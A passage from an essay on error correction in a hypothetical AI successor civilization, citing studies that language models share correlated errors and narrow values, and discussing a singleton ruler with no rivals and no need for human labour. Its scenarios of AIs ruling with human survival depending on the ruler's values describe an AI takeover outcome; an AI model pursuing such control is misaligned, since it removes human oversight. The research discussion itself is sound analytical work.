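Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes this formula from the statistician Leslie Kish. A thousand judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*:

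| Correlation of errors | 10 judges | 1,000 judges | 1,000,000 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The judgments of exact copies that had seen the same evidence would have a correlation close to 1, so any number of copies would count as a single judge.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this correlation in 349 language models, the systems behind chatbots, using about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 71 models, the figure was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent by chance. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, and between more accurate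 models even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked the applicants independently, 0.75²⁰ of them, or 0.3 percent, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, around 20 percent got none. These applicants mostly got the same judgement from every firm, so they had less reason to hope for a different answer from the next one than Columbus did when he took his plan from court to court.

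Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote of the nine would have been right about 94 percent of the time. The actual vote was right 72 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 percent of cases, against an expected 0.02 percent.

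In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to a question. They used five smaller models that anyone can download, each with two prompts, and compared them with some of the most capable models of 2026.

| Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five downloadable models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
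| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five downloadable models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models came from rival companies and answered 91 to 93 percent of the main set of questions correctly, but their mistakes overlapped heavily. Leading and downloadable models shared few errors, so mixing them added independence. Adding the downloadable models to the six leading ones raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90 to 91.5 percent on the main set and from 67.3 to 71.3 percent on a second set. But the group of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better on the main set, at 93.3 percent. The formula measures how much separate information a group has, and a group with less of it can still be right more often if its members are better judges.

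People also share errors. Compulsory sterilization, for example, was popular among experts. Kohli roughly estimates that panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kind of test.

Language models may also resemble one another when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Answers from different models averaged between 71 and 82 percent on a measure of similarity in meaning. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that any two answers to the same request will look alike. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent scored above 80 percent. Pairs in the original study did so two or three times as often,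 so this does not explain all of the similarity. But Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, so we cannot tell whether the models are unusually alike.

For a successor civilization, sharing our values would matter more than sharing our metaphors. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and users of an online advice forum reasoned about 1,618 real moral dilemmas from the forum. The models' ten most frequently mentioned values made up 81.6 percent of all their value mentions, compared with 35.2 percent for the users' top ten. The models judged much as people did where people agreed with one another, but much less so where people were divided. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' judgments of 116 moral vignettes with those of a representative sample of Americans.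 Most models put more weight than the Americans did on care and fairness, relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and each developer's larger models were further from the human answers than its smaller ones.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios in which they had to choose between values, and found that models from different developers systematically prioritized different values.

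All of this is weak evidence about AIs that might one day succeed humanity. Today's developers train their models on much of the same human writing by similar methods, whereas successors might learn from centuries of separate experience, or might all be copies of one system. Hossain and colleagues could not identify why the leading models make similar errors. Difficult questions did not seem to explain it, and one common training method slightly reduced the correlation when they tested it on smaller models. In several of these tests, an "error" is any answer that differs from what most people said, so models that agree with each other against the majority may sometimes be right.

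The formula holds for any set of judges. Correlated errors would make correction harder, and the number of AIs in a civilization is a very poor measure of how many independent opinions it contains.

### No rivals and no need for subjects

Even the most centralized states have faced pressure from outside. Defeat in the Crimean War helped persuade Russian officials that serfdom had to end, and Gu Mu's tour of Western Europe showed China's leaders how far their country had fallen behind. A singleton would have neither foreign enemies nor foreign examples. This difference does not apply to a world of many independent AIs.

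Rulers have also needed their subjects' work. Stalin let peasants leave the collective farms in March 1930 because the spring sowing was in danger. A ruler guided only by costs and benefits will support a group of people as long as

value of their work + value the ruler places on their lives > cost of supporting them

If machines do all the work, the first term falls to zero, and the group's survival depends on what the ruler values. The same would be true of obsolete AIs.

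Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue and need less from taxpayers. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, disputed that oil was the cause. Oil states still need some workers and soldiers, so they are a mild version of a fully automated state.

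A singleton could study human history for examples of failure, or keep a variety of societies within itself, as Bostrom suggests. But a society that depends on the ruler's permission can't shelter people the ruler wants to silence.

A singleton would gain some advantages from having no rivals. States hide their failures partly so that enemies will not exploit them, and they spend money on armies that they could spend on relief. A singleton could admit a mistake without inviting an attack. Losing outside pressure to correct errors would also matter less than it might seem, because that pressure often failed. Having neighbours did not keep China from the Great Leap Forward, and Poland's neighbours punished it for correcting its worst mistake.

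On balance, the absence of outsiders would probably make it harder for a singleton to correct errors. A singleton has no rivals by definition, but it is less certain how much rivals have helped states correct errors, because the evidence comes from a few cases in which several causes acted at once.

### Errors that nobody starves from

Sen's mechanism works because anyone can recognize starvation. AIs would not starve, but some of their policy errors would cause equally obvious failures, such as a collapsed power grid or a spacecraft that missed its target. But a civilization with mistaken values might run its power grid perfectly, meet all its goals and take that success as proof that nothing was wrong.

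The number of dead might also stop being a usable measure of how large an error was. A civilization could switch off a million AIs and keep the files needed to restart them, and it would be unclear whether anyone had died. If someone restarted them, the harm would be easier to repair than that of a famine. But a ruler might also find it easier to switch them off, and to postpone restarting them forever.

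The most direct evidence that a value is mistaken is the testimony of the people it harms, such as those who had been both enslaved and free and preferred freedom. But if a civilization had designed its members to be content with servitude, their testimony would be weak evidence. The civilization could partly test their contentment by letting some of them change their own desires or leave, and seeing what they chose, but it might also have designed them not to want to do either.

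Inconsistency is another kind of evidence, and recognizing it requires no outside standard. Condorcet, for example, was willing to delay freedom for slaves but not equality for women. An AI could search its civilization's laws for similar exceptions, especially those that benefit whoever wrote them, and this would probably be much easier for machines than it was for people. But such a search cannot expose values that are consistently wrong, such as a belief that no digital mind matters at all.

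Independent reflection might catch some of those. Suppose that a civilization lets two groups of AIs think separately about the same moral question, that each has a probability *p* of answering it wrongly, and that their errors have a correlation of *r*. When one group is wrong, the probability that the other is right, and so disagrees with it, is

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)

If each group has a probability *p* of 0.3 of making a given mistake, a second, independent group would expose the first group's mistake 70 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between the groups' mistakes, the figure drops to 35 percent, and if the groups are identical copies, it drops to zero. An AI civilization would therefore have to keep some minds that differ from the rest in origin and training, perhaps including older and less capable ones.

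The calculation assumes that moral questions have right answers, which some philosophers deny. Disagreement between groups would not show which one was mistaken, and the ruler could side with the group that shared its values.

There is strong historical evidence that societies overlook errors in their own values, as Sweden did with compulsory sterilization. There is no direct evidence about AIs, but any civilization that judges itself only by its own goals would have trouble seeing such errors, however intelligent it was.
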